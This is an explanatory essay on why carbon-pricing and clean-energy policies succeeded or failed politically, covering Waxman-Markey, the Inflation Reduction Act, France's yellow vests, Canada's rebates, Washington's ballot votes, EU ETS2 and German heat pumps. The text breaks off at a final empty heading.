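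The strategy barely worked in the House. Forty-four Democrats voted against the bill and eight Republicans voted for it. If those eight had voted no, the bill would have lost 220 to 211.

### Why the Senate never voted

Senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, and it takes 60 of the 100 to stop them. Over the following year one compromise after another failed, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up because no version had close to 60 votes. John McCain, who had sponsored carbon limits and supported them when he ran for president, had dropped out of the effort, and no Republican senator would support any version.

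In the best-known account of the failure, *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) compared the climate bill with the health care reform that the same Congress passed. Both bills were huge and complicated, powerful industries fought them, and the public grew more wary of them. Because only the health care bill passed, the obstacles they shared can't fully explain why the climate bill failed.

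The recession is one such obstacle, and there is evidence that it hurt efforts to limit carbon emissions. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) cites research showing that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose, and that conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts voted against carbon regulation. Skocpol accepts that voters' priorities moved toward jobs, but points out that the climate bill passed the House in the depths of the recession. The recession may still have hurt the climate bill more than the health insurance bill, because people who might lose their jobs are likely to value health insurance more and to be more worried about paying more for electricity.

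Many environmentalists blamed President Obama for weak leadership and for putting health care first. Skocpol heard health reformers complain about his leadership in almost the same words. Obama helped secure the last House votes for Waxman-Markey months before he did the same for health care. When climate campaigners asked for more, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans."

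Emanuel had a point about the vote count. On Christmas Eve 2009 the health bill got exactly 60 votes in the Senate, all from Democrats and two independents allied with them. The climate bill could not reach 60 with those votes alone, because it divided Democrats by region. Skocpol grants that this alone makes the failure unsurprising, but she wanted to explain why Republican support disappeared.

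Skocpol argues that USCAP prepared for the politics of 1990, when Republicans and Democrats had agreed to trade permits for the pollution that causes acid rain. Climate campaigners had spent their money on insider bargaining and advertisements, while health reformers had funded a network of supporters in states and districts. In August 2009 members of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and federal spending, filled town hall meetings to denounce the health and climate bills. Republican politicians came to fear losing primaries to candidates further right. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* agrees that an intense, active group beats broad but shallow support, and criticizes environmentalists for hardly fighting back that summer.

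In January 2010 a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate vote. The Senate had already passed the health bill, so the House could approve the Senate's text, but the climate bill still needed 60 votes. This difference weakens Skocpol's comparison of the two bills, which treats the election as a blow from which health reform recovered and the climate bill did not. It is also unclear how a center-left network would have won over Republicans if they feared their own primary voters. Such a network might have helped more with coal-state Democrats.

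The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap-and-trade post-mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) offers a different diagnosis, faulting the bill's designers for trying to hide the price it put on carbon. A rival bill from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, would have made polluters bid for all the permits and returned most of the money to residents in equal payments. Skocpol also liked this bill because households can understand a check more easily than a permit formula. But it never came to a vote either, so nobody knows whether the checks would have won over any senators.

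### What lobbying did to the odds

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on Waxman-Markey. That total doesn't show what the lobbying achieved, partly because firms lobbied on both sides. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode 2019) estimates its effect.

Meng and Rode first had to work out which firms expected to gain or lose from the bill. At the time, people were betting on its passage in a prediction market, and the prices implied a probability that it would pass. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that they checked whether a firm's share price rose or fell when that probability went up. If the probability rose by 10 percentage points and a firm's shares fell by 0.3% as a result, investors apparently thought the bill would cost the firm about 3% of its value. Meng and Rode then matched these gains and losses with lobbying records.

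Firms that expected to lose from the Waxman–Markey bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain, even though the expected winners spent more in total, according to EPIC's account of the study, *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode modeled lobbying as a contest between the two sides and calculated that it lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. They put the expected cost to society of that drop at $60 billion in 2018 dollars, which implies that the bill's failure cost about $460 billion in total ($60 billion divided by 0.13).

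Even without lobbyists, then, the bill would have been only slightly more likely to pass than to fail, so lobbying may have been an important cause of its failure without being the main one. The 13-point estimate also depends on the contest model and on how accurately a betting market predicted the Senate's decision, and one failed bill can't confirm it. Meng and Rode told Carbon Brief that their data could not show why firms that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively (reposted by Skeptical Science as *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). Those firms may have been better organized, as Olson's argument about small groups with a lot at stake would suggest, or better informed, or also lobbying on related issues.

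They advise targeting free permits more carefully. Each additional dollar of lobbying achieves less than the one before, and opponents get more for their money than supporters do. Giving a permit to a firm that would otherwise fight hard against a bill should therefore help the bill more than giving one to a firm that already supports it. Waxman-Markey's drafters were trying to do something like this, but with much less information about who would lose.

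### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Many Republican voters came to doubt climate science itself, which lobbying doesn't explain. Skocpol attributes much of this doubt to Fox News and allied think tanks, bloggers and radio hosts, who attacked the science from 2007 on. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) says only that the campaign "coincided with a shift in views among Republican voters," not that it caused the shift.

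Solution aversion offers another explanation. In *Solution Aversion*, the Duke University psychologists Campbell and Kay (2014) suspected that Republicans doubted climate change partly because the remedies they kept hearing about were taxes and regulation. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed remedy, which was either a carbon tax or other regulation, or free-market measures such as innovative green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about free-market measures. The remedy made no difference among Democrats.

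A separate study tested people on the left. Participants read about violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws proposed as the remedy. When the remedy was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. So the tendency isn't limited to conservatives or to climate change.

The 33-point gap is large, but the experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If half of 120 participants were Republicans, about 30 Republicans read each version, and with groups that small the true gap could easily be 10 points or 55. Readers may also have been judging the source of the forecast. A conservative who is told that the answer is a new tax might suspect that the forecast comes from a liberal advocate and discount it, which is a fairly ordinary way to treat an unknown source.

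Newer experiments support the basic idea. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) paired issues that did not divide the parties with liberal or conservative solutions. In four experiments, people considered a problem less important when they disliked the solution and more important when they liked it, so the issues became partisan. However, two of the three researchers also ran the 2014 study, so these experiments extend their own work rather than independently replicate it.

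### Support that follows the party

Most Republicans in two national surveys accepted that the climate is changing, which suggests that disbelief is not the main obstacle to limits on carbon emissions. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports surveys of about 1,000 Americans in 2014 and again in 2016. It counted 70% of Republicans as believers in 2014 and 63% in 2016, based on whether they agreed on balance that climate change is happening, is largely caused by people, is dangerous and would slow if emissions fell.

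The psychologists thought that Republicans were reacting to who proposed a policy. In the 2014 survey, each participant read about either a cap-and-trade plan or a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes. Half read that Democrats in the House had proposed it and Republicans opposed it, and half read the reverse. Participants then rated the plan from −3 to +3.

| Average support among | Plan proposed by Democrats | Plan proposed by Republicans |
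|---|---|---|
| Democratic respondents | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republican respondents | −0.07 | 0.67 |

The two groups were 1.52 points apart when Democrats proposed the plan, but only 0.18 apart when Republicans did. The type of plan mattered much less, even though some conservative economists favor the carbon tax. Yet 86% of people said that a policy's content should influence them more than the parties' positions.

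People also thought the other side was more stubborn than it was. They guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic plan at −0.82, but Republicans were almost neutral. This misperception may lead people who support a plan to keep quiet because they expect to be alone.

Van Boven and colleagues also interviewed four former members of Congress, two from each party. The most useful interview was with Bob Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina and the only one of the four still in office in 2009. Inglis had dismissed climate change in the 1990s because, in his words, "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it." His family later helped change his mind, and he proposed a carbon tax offset by cuts in payroll taxes. He still voted against Waxman-Markey, calling it a big tax increase and "hopelessly complicated." In 2010 he lost his primary to a Tea Party candidate by a wide margin.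 Other Republicans noticed his defeat, although climate was just one of several breaks with the party that voters held against him, along with his support for the 2008 bank bailout.

Inglis described speaking about climate change to Republicans in Utah, where air pollution was a local worry. He said nobody asked a question because a loudmouth in the crowd would have attacked anyone who did, but people told him privately that something had to be done. Tim Wirth, a former Democratic senator from Colorado, said that members of Congress vote according to their constituents' views, whatever they believe themselves. Four retired politicians are too few to generalize from, and politicians like to describe themselves as following the voters. But if Wirth is right, it matters a great deal whether members know what their constituents think.

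### What legislators think voters want

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional aides to estimate support for several policies, including limits on carbon dioxide, in their own district or state, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. The aides were often far off and tended to underestimate support for carbon limits. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted impressions, and aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. Perhaps lobbying works partly by persuading an office that voters already agree with the lobbyist.

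Ordinary people make a similar mistake. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The 69% may overstate how many would actually pay, but the guesses were about the same question, so people still underestimated what others would say. Sinclair (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, calls this a "climate of silence," in which people who think few others care say little, which gives others the same impression. *Americans and policymakers underestimate endorsement for the most popular climate solution narrative* (2025) found that policymakers, too, still underestimate how many people share a popular view of how to deal with climate change.

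Better polling alone may not change legislators' votes, because polls of voters' opinions can miss how highly voters rank an issue. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, report that about 60% of Americans say they worry about global warming, but only about 35% call it a top national priority, compared with roughly 75% for the economy. A senator may therefore underestimate public concern about warming and still be right that voters won't reward a vote for carbon limits.

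Yoon and Yang explain the gap with a simple model. People notice prices and wages for themselves, but learn about the climate mostly from others, usually from their own party. The share of a group that becomes concerned moves toward

(1 − *s*) × severity + *s* × peer influence,

where *s* is how much people rely on others, and peer influence is close to 0 when few of their peers are concerned and close to 1 when nearly all are. Suppose that climate change and the economy are equally serious, with a severity of 0.7, and that *s* is 0.8 for the climate and 0 for the economy. In a party where hardly anyone starts out worried about the climate, concern settles near 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. In a party where nearly everyone does, it settles near 94%. The average is 54%, a majority, but the economy has 70% in both parties and comes out ahead. The model reproduces the pattern in the polls but doesn't prove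 that it arose this way. It does suggest that a little more contact between the parties would change nothing, because below a certain threshold each party goes on copying itself.

### Subsidies instead of a price

In 2022 the Democrats tried subsidies instead of a general price on carbon dioxide. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) gave people and companies grants, loans and tax credits to build and buy clean technology. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) cites an estimate of up to $730 billion in tax incentives over ten years. Taxpayers in general bore the cost, so no industry faced charges like those Waxman-Markey would have imposed on coal plants.

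Subsidies also avoided the 60-vote problem. A special procedure lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority, and the Democrats used it to pass the IRA without any Republican votes.

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped to protect it by creating beneficiaries who would oppose its repeal. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, Republican districts were due to get 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, by design. Many observers expected this to work. In February 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, a consultant told Semafor that most of the law's credits would be safe because they benefited Republican districts (*Congress is about to put Biden’s climate strategy to the test*). Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. Elliott's *House Republicans’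 ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ Might Kill Jobs* reported that fourteen House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders to soften the plan.

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax and spending measures that ended the main tax credits for wind and solar power years early. The House vote was 218 to 214, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. Only two House Republicans voted no, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Massie of Kentucky, according to pv magazine. If two more had voted no, the vote would have tied at 216 and the bill would have failed, but no one else on the list of 32 or among the letter's 14 signers voted against it.

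Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, had said he supported the tax credits, and his district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs connected to the law, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. He still voted for the House version in May, explaining that the bill would enact President Trump's whole domestic agenda, which Georgians had "voted for overwhelmingly." The vote is an imperfect test of how much local projects matter, because Carter had to weigh the credits against his party's tax cuts, border spending and president. In a separate vote on wind and solar credits, the local factories might have influenced him more.

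Many of the benefits also hadn't arrived. EHN's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks, putting companies in limbo* summarizes a New York Times report that companies had announced $843 billion of investment since 2022 but spent only $321 billion. The rest was still planned, and workers who had not yet been hired had little reason to lobby Congress. Even so, the losses were concentrated enough that they should have provoked strong opposition. The Spokesman-Review reported that E2, a business group that favors clean energy, counted about 400 large projects that the incentives would have helped, with $132 billion in investment and 120,000 jobs. Many had stopped or were at risk of stalling when the Senate passed the bill.

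The claim that benefits to a district protect a law failed this test, but whether they soften a repeal is harder to judge. CFR's *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) notes that nuclear and geothermal energy kept many of their incentives. But Republicans already tend to favor these technologies, while wind and solar lost their credits early despite having many projects in Republican districts. This seems to reflect party loyalty more than local interest.

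The IRA was also easier to repeal because it passed with a simple majority. Republicans could repeal it the same way, so the promise of ten years of credits was credible only as long as Democrats kept winning elections. Waxman-Markey needed 60 votes in the Senate and never got them, but if it had, its opponents would probably have needed 60 votes to abolish the cap.

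## Carbon taxes in France, Canada and Washington State

Governments usually collect a carbon tax from fuel suppliers, who pass it on to customers in the price of gasoline, diesel and heating gas. Everyone who drives sees the price of gasoline, whereas few voters would ever have seen a Waxman-Markey permit.

Economists like the carbon tax partly because it helps clean technology spread without the government having to choose which one. If a house's gas boiler emits 3 tons a year, a tax of €50 a ton adds €150 to the yearly heating bill, or €2,250 over fifteen years, which makes a heat pump more attractive. The tax also makes insulation and a lower thermostat setting more attractive, and the owner can pick whichever is cheapest for that house. A rule requiring new heating equipment would not leave that choice. But a tenant can't replace the boiler, and somebody who lives far from a bus stop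 may have to drive. These people pay the tax and can do little to reduce it.

### Three adults and an equal rebate

The tax also raises a lot of money. Under an equal rebate, often called a dividend, the government splits the revenue evenly among all adults. Suppose a country has three adults and a tax of €50 a ton.

| Adult | Emissions | Tax paid | Rebate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City tenant without a car | 2 tons | €100 | €250 | +€150 |
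| Suburban driver | 4 tons | €200 | €250 | +€50 |
| Rural commuter with oil heating | 9 tons | €450 | €250 | −€200 |

The tax raises €750, so each adult receives €250. Two of the three receive more than they pay, because the rural commuter's fuel use raises the average to 5 tons, more than either of the others emits. The rebate leaves the incentive to cut emissions almost intact. In a country of millions, a commuter who saved 3 tons by buying an electric car would pay €150 less tax and get practically the same rebate.

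Equal rebates also tend to favor the poor. A carbon tax alone usually hurts poor people more because fuel takes up more of their budget, but rich households burn more fuel and so pay more tax in total.

That comparison of rich and poor leaves out horizontal inequality, the differences in burden among people with similar incomes. The rural commuter may earn the same as the city tenant and still end up €350 a year worse off because of where she lives and how she heats her house. A rebate based on income can't close that gap, because both would get the same amount. A rebate based on the fuel she burns would close it, but would also remove her reason to burn less.

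### The yellow vests

France introduced its carbon tax in 2014 at €7 a ton, raised it to €44.60 by 2018, and planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. In 2018 oil prices were climbing too, and the government was raising the tax on diesel faster than the tax on gasoline, after decades of policies that encouraged people to buy diesel cars. Some poorer households got an energy voucher, but there was no general rebate, and much of the revenue went into the general budget. The same government had just abolished most of the wealth tax, so it was easy to conclude that rural drivers were paying for a tax cut for the rich.

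On November 17, 2018, more than 280,000 people blocked roads and roundabouts across France, wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers must keep in their cars. They came back every Saturday, and some of the protests in Paris turned violent. Besides cheaper fuel, many of them wanted higher incomes, the wealth tax restored and the right to call referendums. Within three weeks the government canceled the carbon tax increase due in January 2019. It also dropped the later increases, and years later the tax was still €44.60 per tonne of CO2.

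The yellow vests had rejected a carbon tax without a rebate. In February and March 2019, during the protests, the economists Douenne and Fabre ran a survey to find out whether an equal rebate would have changed people's minds. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022) reports that most French people would have rejected a tax with the rebate too.

The survey covered more than 3,000 people chosen to represent the French population. It described a tax of €50 a ton, which would add about 11 cents to a liter of gasoline, and a payment of €110 a year to every adult. At those rates, an adult who used no other fossil fuel would break even at 1,000 liters of gasoline a year. Of the respondents, 10% approved of the plan and 70% did not accept it.

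Douenne and Fabre estimated from household spending data that 70% of households would gain money. Only 14% of respondents thought theirs would, and the vast majority expected to lose, as Douenne wrote in a separate article. Few believed the plan would benefit poorer households (20%) or do much about pollution and climate change (17%). A misunderstanding of how drivers react to prices doesn't explain why respondents overestimated their losses. They estimated those reactions correctly in another question, and their expected losses would have been too large even if nobody cut back on fuel.

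People who received correct information about the plan generally took it into account when it was unfavorable but tended to discard it when it was favorable. This difference was greatest among those who already opposed the tax or felt close to the yellow vests. Douenne and Fabre see signs of motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits the opinion they already hold, but they note that distrust or uncertainty would produce the same pattern.

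Distrusting the rebate would be reasonable. An adult who would pay €80 in tax and receive €110 gains €30 if the rebate lasts, but loses €80 if a later government keeps the tax and drops the rebate. She therefore needs to be at least 73% sure that the rebate will last before the plan is worth supporting. This is another case of the credible promise problem, which a leaflet with the right figures doesn't solve.

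Douenne and Fabre found that people opposed the tax partly because they expected to lose from it, and said they would lose partly because they opposed it. To isolate the effect of expecting a loss, they also described plans that paid only the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of people, and assigned these plans at random. Somebody a little over a third of the way up the income scale might see the 40% plan, which would pay her, or the 30% plan, which wouldn't. Because the assignment was random, a difference in acceptance between otherwise similar people must come from the money. Suppose eligibility raised acceptance by 5 percentage points but convinced only one person in ten that she would no longer lose. Being convinced would then have raised acceptance by about 50 points among the people who changed their minds. Douenne and Fabre estimated an effect of roughly that size, and found that being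 convinced that the tax would cut emissions raised acceptance by about 40 points.

*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020), an earlier version of the study, calculated that a majority would approve of the tax if people's beliefs about their own losses and its effects on the poor and the environment were corrected. But new information could convince only a small minority. The 10% approval rate was also measured at an unusually bad time for the tax. In surveys before and after the protests, about half the population accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax.

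### Canada's rebates

In April 2019 Canada's federal government imposed a fuel charge of C$20 per ton of emissions in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own, including Ontario and Saskatchewan. The charge was to rise to C$50 by 2022 and, under a later plan, to C$170 by 2030. All the revenue stayed in the province it came from. Households received a payment based on their size, not their income, and those in rural areas received an extra 10%, later raised to 20%. The parliamentary budget office estimated in 2019 that 80% of households would get back more than they paid.

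The rural supplement was meant to reduce horizontal inequality, but it was small. If the same €750 were divided so that the rural commuter in the example got a rebate 20% larger than each of the others', she would receive about €281 and still lose about €169.

In 2022, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues published a study of Canada and Switzerland, which the newsletter Volts noted at the time were the only countries with such rebates. The researchers questioned the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019, before the charge began, and May 2020. Support changed little, ending within two points of where it started in Ontario and rising five points in Saskatchewan, to 32%. By the last round, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario were in favor, compared with 32% of Conservatives.

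Many Canadians did not notice their carbon tax rebates. Just after the first ones went out, 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average guess was C$149 in Ontario, where the true average was C$217, and C$268 in Saskatchewan, where it was C$444. The rebate was easy to miss partly because the government paid it as a credit on one adult's income tax return.

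To test whether awareness of the rebate would increase support for the charge, the researchers showed half of a sample of 605 people in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate. Support did not change. Those who saw the figure became slightly more likely to think they paid more than they got back, mainly if they were Conservatives. Perhaps the rebate looked small compared with what they thought the charge was costing them.

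Awareness was even lower in Switzerland, where every resident gets an equal share of part of the carbon tax revenue as a discount on health insurance, worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. After more than a decade of these discounts, 85% of the 1,050 people surveyed did not know about them. Telling them modestly raised support for the existing tax, but not for even a small increase. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebates.

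These experiments measured the effect of learning about a rebate, which is not quite the same as the effect of receiving one. The Canadian survey also ended when the charge was only a year old. From 2022 the government sent the rebate directly to households every three months, which should have made it much easier to notice, but political opposition to the charge grew.

The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned to "axe the tax" when food and housing costs were already hurting people. He could also cite a second set of estimates from the budget office, which included lost wages and investment income and found that most households would be worse off by 2030. (In 2024 the office admitted that it had mistakenly included the effects of a separate charge on industry.) In October 2023, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau exempted heating oil from the tax for three years. Heating oil is most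 common in the Atlantic provinces, where the Liberals held most of the seats. Saskatchewan, where people mostly heat with gas, protested at the unequal treatment and stopped collecting the charge on home heating.

The charge had reached C$80 a ton when it ended, or 17.6 cents on a liter of gasoline (Krugel 2025). Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau, had supported carbon pricing but called this policy "too divisive" while running for the Liberal leadership (IFRF, *Canada cuts consumer carbon tax to zero*). On March 14, 2025, his first day as prime minister, he ordered the charge to end on April 1, the day it was due to rise again. The price for large industrial emitters stayed (MoneySense, *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon*). British Columbia also dropped its own carbon tax, which dated from 2008, on April 1. The federal government then proposed to delete the legal framework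 for the charge (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law*, 2025), so bringing it back would take a new law.

The final quarterly rebate for a family of four was up to C$456 (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025*, 2025). That would cover the charge on about 2,600 liters of gasoline, though most families also paid it on heating. Canadians had been getting rebates for almost six years, but the rebates didn't create a group willing to fight for the charge. Supporters of America's Inflation Reduction Act, by contrast, could say that Congress repealed many of its benefits before they arrived. The Liberals won the April 2025 election, but President Trump's tariffs dominated the campaign, so nobody can say how much repealing the charge helped them.

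### What people want from a carbon tax

Most people may prefer other uses of carbon tax revenue to equal rebates. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 40,000 people in 20 countries. In the twelve high-income countries, average support for a carbon tax depended heavily on how the government would spend the revenue.

| Use of the carbon tax revenue | Support in high-income countries |
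|---|---|
| Environmental infrastructure | 63% |
| Subsidies for low-carbon technology | 63% |
| Lower personal income taxes | 57% |
| Payments to the poorest households | 54% |
| Equal payments to all households | 38% |
| Lower corporate income taxes | 37% |

A carbon tax with cash payments, the policy economists favor, is about as popular as a tax cut for corporations. In high-income countries, at most a quarter of respondents thought that low earners would gain from it, while around 40% thought that high earners would.

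Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also examined which beliefs were associated with support for a carbon tax, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a green infrastructure program. Beliefs about whether a policy would reduce emissions and pollution accounted for 24% of the differences in support between respondents. The belief that one's own household would lose accounted for about 15%, and the belief that low earners would lose for 8%. Worry about climate change accounted for only 4%, probably because most people in every country were already worried. Respondents' age, income, politics, driving and other characteristics, including their country, explained just 17%, so it is hard to predict people's support from their circumstances. Still, people without public transport nearby were clearly less supportive.

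These are correlations, and people who dislike a tax may say that it won't work because they dislike it. The researchers tested for this by paying 1,000 Americans for correct answers, and the link between beliefs and support hardly changed. They also showed some respondents a five-minute video on how the three policies work and whom they affect, which raised support. A video about the damage from climate change made people more willing to donate and to sign a petition, but it had little effect on their views on policy.

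This result is more encouraging than those from France and Canada. A full explanation may persuade people when a single figure doesn't. But respondents answered soon after watching the video, without hearing from an opponent. About a third of them neither supported nor opposed a typical policy, and in a referendum they would have to choose a side or not vote.

### Three votes in Washington State

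Washington State has voted on carbon pricing three times. Supporters first proposed returning the revenue through tax cuts, then two years later proposed spending it on clean energy.

| Vote | Proposal | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Carbon tax, with the money used to cut other taxes | 41% | 59% | Rejected |
| 2018 | Carbon fee, with the money spent mainly on clean energy | 43% | 57% | Rejected |
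| 2024 | Repeal of the state's permit market | 38% | 62% | Market kept |

The 2016 tax would have started at $15 a ton and risen a year later to $25, or about 22 cents on a gallon of gasoline. It had no equal payments, although Volts calls it a fee-and-dividend policy. Most of the revenue would have funded a one-percentage-point cut in the state sales tax, along with a credit for low-paid workers and a tax cut for manufacturers. Families would have seen the higher gasoline price at every fill-up but got the money back a few cents at a time through lower sales tax. Yoram Bauman, the economist who led the campaign, hoped that a tax that didn't enlarge the government would appeal to conservatives. It won over few of them and lost part of the left. Some unions, environmentalists and groups representing people of color wanted the money spent on clean energy and on the places with the worst pollution,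 and state analysts expected the plan to cause a budget shortfall.

The 2018 fee also started at $15 a ton, and its drafters gave those groups most of what they had asked for. This time the left was largely united, but oil companies led by BP paid for most of a campaign against the fee that spent about $31 million, roughly twice what supporters spent. Its advertisements stressed the cost to drivers and correctly pointed out that several large polluters would be exempt. The plan used the revenue much as respondents in the international survey preferred, and its share of the vote was two points higher than in 2016. Mildenberger and colleagues cite Washington as a place where polls had overestimated support for a carbon tax.

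In 2021 Washington's legislature created a market for emissions permits without a public vote. The market began in 2023, and for part of that summer the state had the most expensive gasoline in the country. Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, paid for much of the effort to put a repeal on the 2024 ballot.

The earlier fee proposals had set a price per ton, which opponents could convert into cents per gallon. The permit price fluctuated, so the two sides argued over how much it added to the price of gasoline. By the fall of 2024, the permit price had fallen to less than half its 2023 peak. The benefits had also become easier to see. Young people were riding buses free, many low- and middle-income households had just received a $200 credit on their electricity bills, and voters could read on the ballot that repeal would reduce funding for transportation, clean air and other programs. The oil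 industry mostly stayed out of the campaign, and the market's defenders raised about $16 million.

The default had changed too. Voters who weren't sure what a carbon price would do could vote no to keep things as they were, which meant having no carbon price in 2016 and 2018 but keeping the existing carbon market in 2024. Fernandez and Rodrik's model of reform predicts something like this, since people who have lived with a policy know roughly how it affects them.

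Three votes can't show which of these differences mattered most. The default is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Canada's charge had also been in force for years. The visibility of the cost may explain part of the contrast. Canadians knew the charge to a tenth of a cent per liter, and for a time Ontario's Conservative government made gas stations display stickers that showed it without mentioning the rebate. In Washington the cost was harder to determine, and voters could name things that the money had bought. Economists tend to count a clear and predictable price as an advantage of a tax, but that clarity may have made Canada's charge harder to sustain politically.

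### Europe's price on heating and road fuel

The European Union is about to make a similar attempt in 27 countries at once. A second permit market, ETS2, will price the carbon in road fuel and in heating fuel for buildings. It was due to start in 2027, but in March 2026 the EU postponed it to January 1, 2028, officially to give member states more time to prepare, according to ICAP's *EU officially adopts the 2040 climate target, postpones ETS 2* (2026).

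The politics of fuel prices also played a part. A broad majority of member states had asked for stronger protection against high prices, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes agreement on key safeguards for the new emissions trading system* (2026). Ministers approved new rules in October 2026. When the permit price passes €45 a ton, in 2020 prices, the EU will release 40 million extra permits instead of 20 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). Before inflation, €45 is almost exactly the rate at which France froze its carbon tax, and it adds about 10 cents to a liter of gasoline.

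The price can still rise above the threshold. The relief also allows more emissions. S&P Global reported that up to 80 million permits a year could enter the market this way until the end of 2029, while the cap is supposed to shrink by 60 million a year. The supply of permits could therefore grow in a year when enough of them are released.

The EU plans to pay some people before they bear the cost. Permit auctions will begin in 2027, a year before the market starts, and governments can draw on up to €3 billion in early financing. A Social Climate Fund will help vulnerable households pay for better heating and transport, and can temporarily support their incomes. In BEUC's *Joint letter calling upon EU Member States to implement ETS2*, 50 consumer groups, companies and other organizations argued that early spending on measures such as renovations and heat pumps would make the public more willing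 to accept the carbon price.

In late November 2026, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic called for a further delay of ETS2, to 2030 (Euronews, *Visegrad Group leaders demand ETS2 delay to 2030*, 2026). Incomes there are lower than in western Europe, and many Polish homes still burn coal, so the same carbon price per ton takes a larger share of a family's budget. Eight other countries had already warned that further delays would prolong Europe's dependence on imported fuel and endanger clean investment (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026).

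German Chancellor Merz also rejected any further change, telling the Commission that companies and households needed certainty, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026). Germany has had a national carbon price on these fuels since 2021, so a European price poses less of a risk there. National leaders cannot move the date on their own, because the Council and the European Parliament would have to amend the law again.

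## Germany's law to replace gas and oil heating

Germany already had a carbon price on heating fuel when its government decided in 2023 to regulate heating systems as well. About 75% of German households heat with gas or oil. Emissions from home heating have barely changed in twenty years and make up roughly a fifth of the country's carbon emissions. The government wanted new heating systems to run mainly on renewable energy, which in many houses would have meant installing a heat pump.

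### Why the same heater is cheap in one house and expensive in another

A heat pump works like a refrigerator in reverse. A very cold liquid absorbs heat from the outside air or the ground, even in winter, and evaporates. A compressor squeezes the vapor, which makes it hotter. The vapor then passes its heat to the water in the radiators and turns back into liquid. Because the electricity moves heat instead of making it, the house gets more energy as heat than the pump uses as electricity. The ratio of heat delivered to electricity used over a year is the performance factor. At a factor of 3, one kilowatt-hour of electricity delivers three kilowatt-hours of heat.

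*The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* (Kistinger, Kögel and colleagues, 2026) puts the factor's usual range at 2 to 4. Poorly insulated houses tend toward the low end because they often need hotter water in the radiators, and the pump uses more electricity to supply it. At the study's 2023 prices of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas and 23 cents for electricity, a heat pump is cheaper to run than a gas boiler only if its factor is above about 2.9 (23 ÷ 8). The table applies the study's figures to an average single-family house of 130 square meters built before 1984.

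| Heating system | Energy cost over 20 years | Compared with gas |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler | €33,800 | – |
| Heat pump, factor 4 | €24,050 | €9,750 less |
| Heat pump, factor 2 | €48,100 | €14,300 more |

These figures do not include a carbon price. A price of €50 a ton would add about 1 cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of gas, and the heat pump would then break even at a performance factor of about 2.6.

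The owner also has to pay for the conversion, which may include new radiators or insulation. Among 110 households that had switched to heat pumps, half paid between €150 and €410 per square meter, or about €20,000 to €53,000 for an average house, and a quarter paid more. An owner whose boiler has failed must buy a new heating system anyway, so the extra cost is smaller than these totals, but the total for a particular house is hard to predict.

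### From the leak to the law

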